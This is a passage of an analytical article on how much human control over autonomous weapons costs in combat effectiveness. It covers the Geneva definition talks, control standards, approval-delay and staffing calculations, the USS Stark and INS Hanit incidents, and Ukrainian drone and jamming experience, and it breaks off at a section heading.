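# Human control of autonomous weapons and its cost in combat effectiveness

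## What human control requires and when it becomes excessive

Human control of autonomous weapons means the rules and practices that armed forces and governments use to keep people in charge of weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Some rules require a person to approve every attack. Others require only that a person watch the weapon and be able to stop it, or set limits before launch on where it may go and what it may hit. The rules are meant to prevent wrongful attacks, but they can also cause a force to lose engagements, equipment and lives. Soldiers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much loss to accept for a given amount of control.

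Suppose ten drones come within range of a warship's gun at the same moment, thirty seconds from the hull. The captain has ordered an officer to check each track on the screen and approve each shot, which takes five seconds per track. Even if the gun never misses and takes no time to turn, it stops six drones, and four hit the ship. On automatic, it might have stopped nine. (These figures are illustrative.) But if another track is the ship's own helicopter, returning with a dead radio, the officer may recognise it, whereas a gun on automatic may well shoot it down. The order that lets four drones through may therefore save the helicopter, and the captain has to give it before knowing what will appear on the screen.

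### Autonomy and the position of the human

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator performing those tasks. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its shape or sophistication. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a Turkish broadcaster's news explainer, points out that not every military drone qualifies and not every autonomous weapon uses artificial intelligence. These weapons are contentious because the person who activates one may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

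A person can have one of three roles in an autonomous weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. The crew of the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, flies the drone from the ground over a satellite link and decides whether to release each missile. With a human on the loop, also known as supervised autonomy, the weapon can attack without approval while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or supervises at the moment of attack. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, and dives on the source.

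The human's position depends on how a crew uses a weapon, while autonomy depends on what the weapon can do. A ship's gun with an automatic mode does not lose that mode because the captain has ordered the crew to approve each shot. Diplomats have also defined autonomous weapons by capability. Since the 2010s, states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a definition by consensus. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating the system. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the words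 "is capable of" apply to everything after them and that the system's intended purpose does not matter. On that reading, the ship's gun is an autonomous weapon even when an officer approves every shot, provided it could kill someone without that approval.

It is harder to say how specific a person's choice must be for the person, rather than the weapon, to have selected the target. In den Bosch distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves from a category within which the system does the picking. By that standard, an operator who tells a missile to attack "the column on that ridge" has selected the target, but one who tells it to attack "tanks" has left the selection to the missile. US policy makes nearly the same distinction, classing a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.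 A fire-and-forget missile that guides itself to an aircraft the pilot chose therefore falls outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon.

Small changes in wording can affect which weapons the definition covers. When the chair put "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the draft of December 2025, some delegations feared that the extra verb would narrow the definition, because it might exclude a weapon whose operator had described the target in advance. The chair therefore added a clause under which a weapon still meets the definition if a human sets the target's parameters, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The final wording created a different problem by replacing the earlier drafts' "functionally integrated" components with components "operating together". The international lawyer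 Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new phrase is much looser. In a network of sensors and launchers, one node may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next, so it is hard to specify in advance which combination counts as the weapon. This matters in practice on the ship, where the track on the officer's screen may come from another vessel's radar, and control over the gun alone does not correct an error that began there.

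The argument over definitions extends beyond Geneva. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons has exposed the same lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Three standards of control

Knowing where the human stands does not tell us whether the human's presence is worth anything. Three standards compete to answer that.

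The campaign group Article 36 was the first to demand "meaningful human control" over attacks, meaning control that is substantive and not merely nominal. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the light means, is in the loop but fails this standard. It is less clear what would meet it, though campaigners and humanitarian organisations have proposed some requirements. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the civil society coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls users' understanding of how the system functions a key component. It adds that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for an attack without meaningful human control. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says control is meaningful only if states have tested the weapon in realistic and variable conditions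 and its targeting functions are adequately predictable and reliable.

Meaningful human control does not require live approval of every shot, although some supporters of the phrase read it that way. An officer who has five seconds to decide on each track may exercise very little real control. A crew that knows its gun well, has set it to fire only at fast objects closing from the open sea, and keeps a hand on the stop switch arguably exercises more. The standard's weakness is that it has no agreed threshold, so a gun crew cannot tell from it how much understanding is enough.

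The wording from the UN talks is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft on which the expert group had provisionally agreed by December 2025, such judgement and control is "needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. That means above all international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, with its duties to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack. States "should" secure it through a list of measures:

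- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in mid-mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
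- a defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets.

The list does not include approval of each attack. Strictly, it does not include a communications link either, because a weapon that disables itself after an hour can satisfy the fourth measure with no operator in contact. In den Bosch had earlier asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" allows people to sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The December list strongly suggests that it does.

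The text that the group adopted in September 2026 is less detailed. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations were still negotiating the paragraphs on the human role, as a single package, on the evening before the last day. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The qualifier "context-appropriate" also appears to be gone. The chair referred only to "control and human judgment" when presenting the report a week later, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review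 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

An earlier restriction on targets was gone by July. The ICRC wanted it restored in a form that would limit these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It reasoned that other objects can change status. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move troops and then return it, and a weapon launched while the army is using the bus may hit it after it is full of civilians again.

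The adopted text therefore leaves open how much human control it requires, and governments have begun to offer their own interpretations. Turkey stated on the final day, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the later session that human control matters for compliance with the law but that states should choose its forms. The dispute will continue, because a conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force undecided, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

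The third standard is already in force in the United States. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is broader than control of the machine because it includes deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which a commander can do hours before it strikes. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

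The directive is flexible, but it still sets specific requirements. Operators must have training and an interface they can easily understand. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must also approve certain systems before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, nor does it ban any class of autonomous weapon.

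So all three standards could permit the ship's captain to switch the gun to automatic. They differ more over who judges whether the control is adequate. Under the American standard, the Pentagon judges its own weapons, and Russia wants every state to judge its own. Supporters of meaningful human control want a binding treaty, which outsiders could cite to argue that a government's control is inadequate.

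### Combat effectiveness and the over-constrained force

Combat effectiveness is how well a force achieves its military aim. The relevant measures are targets hit, attacks stopped, own losses, cost and time. In the ship's case, the attacks stopped are six drones out of ten, and own losses are dead and wounded sailors and damage to the hull. Cost includes ammunition and the people who must sit at screens, and time is the interval between detecting a drone and firing at it. For an attacking weapon like the Harpy, the first measure would be the number of radars it destroys.

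A limit on a weapon seldom affects all of these measures in the same way. Live approval slows the ship's gun, so it stops fewer drones. It can also save ammunition, if the officer declines to shoot at decoys, and reduce friendly fire, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. Because friendly fire adds to a force's own losses, an order that sacrifices effectiveness to protect others may recover some of it. The claim that control reduces effectiveness is therefore of little use without a stated measure, and which measure matters most depends on the situation. Avoiding wasted shots is important for an escort with twenty interceptors left and no resupply, while speed matters more for a base with full magazines and drones overhead.

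A force is over-constrained when it is under a limit whose loosening would improve the overall outcome, even after one counts the added civilian harm and friendly fire. This is a comparison, and the ship's case shows how it runs. Suppose every drone that gets through kills two sailors. With live approval four get through and eight sailors die; on automatic one gets through and two die. Loosening the order saves six lives per raid. Against this, suppose that automatic fire adds a probability *p* per raid of shooting down an airliner with 150 people aboard. Let *w* be the weight one gives to a passenger's life relative to a sailor's. The order is excessive if

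6 > *w* × *p* × 150.

If all lives count equally (*w* = 1), the break-even point is a probability of 4 percent per raid. On an empty ocean *p* is close to zero, so the order restricts the ship too much. Under a busy air route *p* may exceed 4 percent, and the same order is then justified. If a force should accept three deaths among its own sailors to avoid one among bystanders, *w* is 3 and the threshold falls to about 1.3 percent.

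The threshold is easy to calculate, but it is hard to show that the gun's risk falls below it. Suppose the gun has fought fifty raids on automatic without ever shooting at an airliner. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that record is still compatible with a true risk of about 6 percent per raid, which is above the threshold. Lowering that upper bound to 4 percent would take about seventy-five clean raids, and they would have to resemble the next one. When sailors die because an approval came late, the loss is obvious at once, but nobody can identify the passengers whom an approval saved. Failing to shoot can also harm civilians, since a drone that gets past a base's guns may come down on the town behind it.

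Some people reject the comparison altogether because they believe a person has a duty to make the decision to kill, and that a favourable casualty count does not remove that duty. The ICRC's objection that autonomous weapons aimed at people would risk hitting wounded or surrendering soldiers is different. It concerns consequences, so it belongs in the comparison, and better sensors could in principle weaken it. Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability depends on meaningful control, an objection that would stand even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a crew. The law contains both absolute rules and rules that weigh consequences. It forbids attacks on civilians as such, whatever the gain, but its proportionality rule weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. A commander can therefore use the comparison only to choose among lawful orders. A person who regards control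 as a duty can accept every figure in the ship's case, agree that the ship lost six sailors because of the order, and still keep the order.

### Where control acts

Humans exercise control over autonomous weapons at several points, so a force can be too constrained at one point and too loosely controlled at another. Describing a force as having more or less control overall obscures these differences.

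1. Live approval is the officer's yes before each shot. It takes seconds, and it takes people.
2. The link carries the approval, or the order to stop, to the weapon. A ship's gun has a cable. A drone far behind enemy lines depends on a radio signal that the enemy can jam.
3. The reviewer's judgement determines what an approval is worth. Here the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which the December draft asked states to mitigate as far as possible.
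4. Limits set before launch fix the area, the duration, the kinds of target and the number of attacks. They work without an officer or a link, but they stay as they are when the battle changes.
5. Review before fielding takes place long before the raid, when testers, lawyers and officials decide whether the ship gets the gun at all. A dangerous weapon may never reach the crew, and a good one may reach them late.

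## The time and staff that live approval takes

A crew trying to stop an incoming missile works through several steps in order. The radar detects an object, a computer tracks it long enough to establish its course and speed, and the crew judges what it is. Somebody then orders a shot, the interceptor flies out, and the crew checks whether it hit. If it missed and there is still time, they shoot again. Live approval comes just before the shot. While the missile keeps flying, the officer has to notice the request, look at the track, compare it with the traffic they expect in the area, perhaps ask a colleague, and answer.

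### One missile

In an illustrative case, a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 24 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, so it will hit in 80 seconds. Tracking takes 15 seconds and approval takes 20. Each shot takes 15 seconds, from firing to seeing the result, and stops the missile with probability 0.6. If the shots succeed or fail independently, *n* shots stop the missile with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

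After tracking, the crew has 65 seconds left, enough for four shots if none needs approval. If the officer approves the whole engagement once, 45 seconds remain, enough for three shots. If the officer must approve every shot, each attempt takes 35 seconds and the crew has time for only one. A missile travelling at 800 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds, which leaves time after tracking for one shot, and only if it doesn't need approval.

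| Approval required | Shots at 300 m/s | Chance of stopping it | Shots at 800 m/s | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 97% | 1 | 60% |
| Once per engagement | 3 | 94% | 0 | 0% |
| Before every shot | 1 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

Approval time lowers the ship's chance only when the delay is long enough to lose it a shot. With a single approval of 5 seconds, the time the officer took over each drone in the earlier example, the ship would lose no shots, because it has 5 seconds to spare after its fourth. If the approval took 21 seconds, the ship would lose two shots and its chance would drop to 84 percent.

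The officer can also start deciding while the computer is still tracking. In the example, the officer waits for a finished track. An officer who starts as soon as the object appears gets through 15 of the 20 seconds needed to decide before the track is finished, and the ship gets all four shots at the slower missile. However, the officer then has to judge a track whose course and speed are still uncertain. Starting early doesn't help against the faster missile, because the decision comes with 10 seconds left and a shot needs 15.

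Earlier detection would help more. Detecting the slower missile 6 km farther out, or the faster one 16 km farther out, would make up for the 20 seconds that approval takes. But a sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon of the ship's own radar until it is a few tens of kilometres away at most, so an aircraft or another ship has to provide the extra range.

The example probably overstates the loss from waiting for approval in one respect. Shots can fail for a shared reason, such as a decoy that fools every interceptor, and then the fourth shot adds much less than calculated. Approval also need not add any delay when interceptors are slow. The Skyhammer, a jet-powered interceptor from Cambridge Aerospace, has a top speed of 700 km/h according to Janes, so it needs about 50 seconds to cover 10 km. A crew could launch an interceptor of that speed at once and approve the attack while it is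 in flight, provided the design lets them call it off.

Other defenders have no time to spare. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones with machine guns mounted on vehicles, used to have about a minute to react. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut that to six seconds. That is barely enough time for the gunner to decide to fire, and too little for a separate approval.

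Requiring one approval per engagement lets through nearly 4 more missiles in every 100. Whether that is justified depends largely on how many harmless aircraft the ship meets. Suppose the crew considers a wrongful shootdown as bad as a hit on the ship. If the ship meets as many harmless aircraft as missiles, the approval is justified when it saves more than about 4 harmless aircraft in 100. If harmless aircraft outnumber missiles by a hundred to one, it need only save more than about 4 in 10,000. Requiring approval before every shot lets through 37 more missiles in 100, so it has to save about ten times as many aircraft. Another look at the same track a few seconds later is unlikely to save that many more.

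### Approving a mode in advance

The captain can avoid much of this loss by approving a defensive mode before any missile appears. For example, the captain can order the gun to fire at anything low and fast that closes on the ship from the open sea. That one decision covers every engagement until the captain withdraws it. In the example, the ship regains all four shots at the slower missile and the one shot at the faster missile. US policy makes an exception for this kind of supervised defence when a ship or base faces a mass attack.

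With advance approval, the officer supervises while the gun tracks and shoots, so the gun no longer has to wait for their decision. Suppose the officer again needs 20 seconds to recognise a track. Tracking takes 15, so the gun fires its first shot 5 seconds before the officer has decided, though they can still prevent later shots. If the track is the ship's own helicopter, one shot may be enough to bring it down. Advance approval therefore recovers nearly all the lost time but gives up part of the protection against a wrong first shot. How much protection it gives up depends on how well the captain described the targets beforehand.

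It also depends on someone having switched the mode on. That can go wrong, as it did when missiles hit two warships while their defences were idle.

### The Stark and the Hanit

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was fighting Iran, and American forces regarded Iraq as practically an ally. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) released the investigation report in response to a records request, with many passages blacked out.

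Sharp's team reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute. The ship's radar picked up the aircraft at 20:58. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning, and the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the operations room, answered, "No, wait." The Mirage turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody in the room noticed. The aircraft fired its first missile at 21:07. The tactical action officer did not see the change of course, send for the captain or order the radio warnings until then. The sailor who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50. The ship's second-in-command was sitting at the weapons control console and had to get up so that another officer could start it. The first missile struck at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. The Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout, and the Stark did not fire any weapons.

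Four minutes passed between the turn and the first hit, enough time for twelve 20-second approvals. No one had asked for permission to fire, so slow approval did not cause the hit. The rules of engagement made the captain responsible for protecting the ship and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp judged the rules "sufficient" for the Stark to defend itself before the first hit, according to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis. He also found that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

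The best evidence for blaming the crew is an encounter three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage approached the USS Coontz, a destroyer in the same force. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, the Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship, so the encounter shows that a crew in that force could get ready in time, but not that it would have fired.

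Still, a control practice did play a part. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in a manual mode because on automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. This was reasonable, because Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months without attacking an American warship, and even a small risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft outweighed a small gain in protection. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, commanders in the Gulf also worried about political incidents, and their briefings may have taught crews more restraint than the written rules required. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the conduct of the Coontz.

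Even automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. The missiles came in near the edge of the arc the Phalanx could cover, and the crew never turned the ship to give it a clear shot. The gun had a wiring fault and had intermittently failed a test. Its crew had not fired it, even for practice, since 22 March. Unnamed officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* found it troubling that the gun had raised no alarm, which it should have done even in manual. Sharp's finding that the gun was still in stand-by, and not yet in manual, may explain why it didn't.

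Human error explains most of the loss, but the error did so much damage because the gun could not fire until a person acted, and for several minutes nobody did. If the officer is distracted, absent or mistaken about the threat, a ship with its gun on manual has no last defence. Estimates of how long live control takes must include these lapses as well as the 20 seconds an attentive officer needs.

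The Israeli corvette INS Hanit carried 64 Barak missiles for shooting down other missiles, as well as a Phalanx, decoys and jammers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006). On 14 July 2006, off the Lebanese coast, a C-802 cruise missile fired by Hezbollah struck its stern and killed four sailors. An inquiry under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had switched off the Barak system an hour earlier without telling the captain. The Jerusalem Post reported the inquiry's other main finding, that vital intelligence had not reached the ships. Military Intelligence maintained that it had told the navy about Hezbollah's missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one officer had a gut feeling that there might be such a missile and said so, but senior officers on board dismissed the idea as "imaginary and groundless".

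Senior naval officers said they had deactivated the Barak because they did not know that Hezbollah had such weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*. No rule about human control kept it off. The navy treated the matter as a failure by individuals. The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* reported that the navy removed the electronics officer who had switched off the system, barred him from serving on ships, and kept the captain from a combat post in his next assignment.

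The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, did not accept that the crew could have prevented the hit. He pointed out that the crews of two other ships had seen the missile on their instruments and mistaken it for Israeli jets coming home from Lebanon. This suggests that a crew with the Barak switched on would have refused to approve the shot, but it does not show that the hit was unavoidable, because an automatic Barak would not have needed their approval. It might have stopped the missile, though it might also have shot down a pilot if real jets had been flying the same course on another evening.

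On both ships the captain was wrong about the state of the defences, which matters for the proposal to approve a defensive mode in advance. The Hanit's captain did not know that the Barak was off, and Brindel believed that the Stark was at a higher state of readiness than his officers on watch did. Advance approval lets the captain decide at a calmer moment, but the order still has to reach the people at the consoles, and somebody has to check that the system stays in the mode the captain chose.

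### Many weapons for one operator

So far one crew has faced one attack. When a force runs many weapons at once, people become scarce as well as seconds. Researchers who study teams of robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", the period for which it works usefully while the operator ignores it, and compared this with the attention it demands. Applied to weapons, the formula is

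weapons per operator = (time a weapon can work alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1.

If a drone flies by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten of them, attending to one while the other nine fly. This number is called fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to a robot's activity time and interaction time and described how to measure it. A force can therefore raise fan-out by building machines that need help less often or by making the help take less time.

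By this formula, one person can handle approvals for fewer weapons when targets appear more often. Suppose each weapon needs a 20-second approval whenever it finds a target. If each finds one every five minutes, it works alone for 280 seconds at a time, and one person can serve 15 weapons. If each finds one every minute, one person can serve only three. A unit staffed for a quiet patrol will therefore have far too few people in a battle.

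Even the lower figure is probably optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the number an operator can run falls further below it as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. An operator who trusts the nine-minute drone for only two minutes keeps checking it early, and can run three drones instead of ten. Too much trust also wastes time, because a drone that has finished its task or got stuck sits idle while its operator thinks it is busy.

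One person may also control many machines but do it badly. Crandall and Cummings (2007) therefore treated the number of robots a team should have and the effectiveness of the whole team as separate predictions. They noted that most human-robot teams in service at the time still needed several people for each robot.

### Many targets at once

Fan-out is calculated as if the weapons take turns needing review, but an enemy has every reason to send targets in bunches. Requests that arrive close together can overload reviewers who have enough time, on average, to handle them all. In another illustrative case, six requests arrive per minute on average, at random moments, and each takes 20 seconds to review. A target that appears while every reviewer is busy escapes. Two reviewers would lose 40 percent of the targets, even though the requests average 120 seconds of work per minute, which is exactly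 what two reviewers can do.

The calculation comes from telephone engineering, where the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out how many callers would find all the lines engaged. Let *A* be the average amount of work, measured in reviewers (here 2), and *c* the number of reviewers on duty. Then

share of targets lost = (*A*^*c* / *c*!) ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^*c*/*c*!).

| Reviewers | Targets lost | Share of the time each reviewer is working |
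|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 21% | 53% |
| 4 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 4% | 39% |

To cut the losses to 4 percent, the force has to employ five people who sit idle for most of the shift. A commander short of soldiers will be tempted to reassign two of them, and then a fifth of the targets will get through.

Shorter reviews reduce losses without extra staff. If each review takes 10 seconds, three reviewers lose only 6 percent of requests, which is one reason there is a constant risk of hurried approvals that check very little. Sharing work between posts also helps. Suppose three posts each have three reviewers and the same load as before. Working separately, each post loses 21 percent of its requests. If all nine reviewers can take requests from any post, the loss falls to 7.5 percent with no extra staff. Ukraine has begun to make such sharing possible by letting operators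 control drones from a distance. Pakhnyuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* that operators can now fly interceptor drones from protected sites in cities such as Kyiv and Lviv. This requires a working communications link.

The losses also shrink if targets remain available for longer. With three reviewers, almost none of those targets escape, because the reviewers clear the backlog when requests slow down. A single reviewer would still fall further and further behind, since six requests arrive each minute and one person can handle only three.

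Much of the time pressure in modern targeting comes from commanders rather than from the target. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time, as when missiles are already in flight, from one that commanders induce by expecting people to keep pace with a machine. Its example of induced shortage is Israel's use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli sources told journalists that the software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. If those accounts are right, commanders could have relieved the pressure by adding reviewers or accepting fewer strikes, options that a ship's captain facing an incoming missile does not have.

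### Reviewers and interceptors in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers system presents its users with a similar volume. It analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. The system does not fire weapons itself. People validate the targets and decide which deserve scarce ammunition. One question raised in the article is at what point exhausted analysts will be approving targets without properly checking them.

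Spread over a week, 12,000 identifications come to a little more than one a minute. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take about 67 hours, less than the weekly work of two people. At ten minutes each, it would take 2,000 hours, or fifty people working forty hours a week. An army of Ukraine's size could assign fifty analysts to this work, so it can check these targets properly, at least when they are not about to move. How thoroughly it checks them will depend largely on how many staff it assigns.

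Ukraine is trying to use fewer operators for supply flights. Its defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed programme for military technology, are expanding a system in which one person directs a group of cargo drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. That is impressive, but the ministry is promoting the technology, and delivering supplies involves no decision to attack.

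*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a similar raid, in which one pilot in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, controls five bombers to save manpower. Such a unit has to plan around the limit in the fan-out formula. If each bomber needs three minutes of the pilot's attention over the target and all five arrive together, the last one circles for twelve minutes within range of enemy fire. Staggering the take-offs avoids this wait, but it also gives the defenders time to attack the bombers one by one.

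Control of a whole group is less advanced for interceptors. Several companies are working on it, and Brave1 has promised that a person will always remain in the chain of decisions, according to ITnews' *Украина разрабатывает рои дронов-перехватчиков для защиты от российских атак*, a Russian-language report from April 2026. A representative of Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, regarded true swarms, whose members coordinate among themselves, as technology for the future because current algorithms were not yet effective enough for real combat.

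The pressure to automate interception comes from Russia's Geran-2, a version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone that is cheap enough to send in very large numbers. Jack Watling's RUSI commentary *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* describes 75 of them attacking one Patriot air-defence battery in succession. The battery shot down 73 and was still damaged. Mobile gun crews worked well for a time against low-flying Gerans, but they required some 50,000 people. Very little of the crews' work was getting approvals; they were mostly driving into position and firing guns, so removing an approval rule would have freed few of them. Replacing the crews with interceptor drones could free many, whether or not a person approves each attack.

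Octopus, which Britain and Ukraine developed together, is one of those drones. In April 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it would buy 8,000 of them (Fenbert, 2026, *Kyiv to buy 8,000 Octopus interceptor drones for Ukrainian military*). The Cipher Brief's article describes Octopus as designed to detect and destroy drones without a human approving each intercept. The article argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules people set beforehand.

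Other accounts of Octopus describe less autonomy. Watling describes image recognition that guides the drone by itself in the final phase of flight. Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions* quotes Ukraine's General Staff on an automatic module for tracking targets. An operator could still pick out each Geran and order each attack on a drone with both features, which would make Octopus only semi-autonomous in US terms. The claim that it needs no approval rests on the opinion article, so the drone doesn't prove that Ukraine has given up approving intercepts.

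Another Ukrainian interceptor keeps the operator's approval while automating 95 percent of the process from launch to impact, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*. Its maker, a member of Brave1, has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage, and the system then flies the drone to the target, identifies it and attacks. If selection and command take 20 seconds and the flight takes five minutes, one operator could in principle handle 16 interceptors at a time. Most of the labour saving comes from automating the flight, and approval takes little of the operator's time as long as the targets arrive one at a time.

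Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, a figure that UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* attributes to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. At 20 seconds each, approving those interceptions would have taken about 19 hours of staff time across the whole country that month. But Gerans arrive in salvos, so a post under their route may need dozens of approvals within a few minutes and none for the rest of the week. A commander there could require approval of each interception on ordinary nights and authorise automatic fire when a large raid approaches, after making sure that no Ukrainian aircraft or drones will be in that part of the sky.

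## Dependence on a communications link

A commander who insists on approving each attack needs a connection to the weapon. A drone has to send back pictures so that a person can see what it is about to hit, and it has to receive that person's commands. Without the pictures, an operator can still order the attack but doesn't know what the drone will strike. If the attack needs approval, the drone has to stay in contact until the approval arrives, and if somebody must always be able to call off the attack, the link has to hold until impact.

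Most of the evidence on how often communications links stay connected comes from Ukraine, particularly from small first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles, steers by radio, and usually crashes the drone into the target, where its charge explodes.

### How radio links fail

Jammers drown out the pilot's signal by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Russian forces use portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment and larger ones to cover much wider areas. A drone that loses contact either drops or keeps flying straight ahead, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024), so a lost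 link may also endanger people who were not the target.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one Ukrainian FPV team's own count of sorties lost to jamming and interference. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with the team in the Donbas for six months. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning accounted for about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. Some of these losses were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly running.

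Dependence on radio can also delay take-off. A dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies, and Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. When Ukrainian units announced their own jamming in advance, the team stayed on the ground, sometimes for hours. These delays don't lower the hit rate, which counts only drones that take off, but the target may have driven away by the time the team can launch.

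Terrain disrupts the link mainly at the end of the flight, when the drone descends and trees, buildings and hills come between it and a pilot who may be 10 km away. Pilots sometimes respond by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it there. This works tolerably against a truck but badly against a doorway, and it leaves nobody controlling the drone for the last few seconds of a nominally human-controlled attack. A second drone, if one is available, can relay the signal over the obstacle.

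Even a working link can be slow. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

### Attacks on the operators

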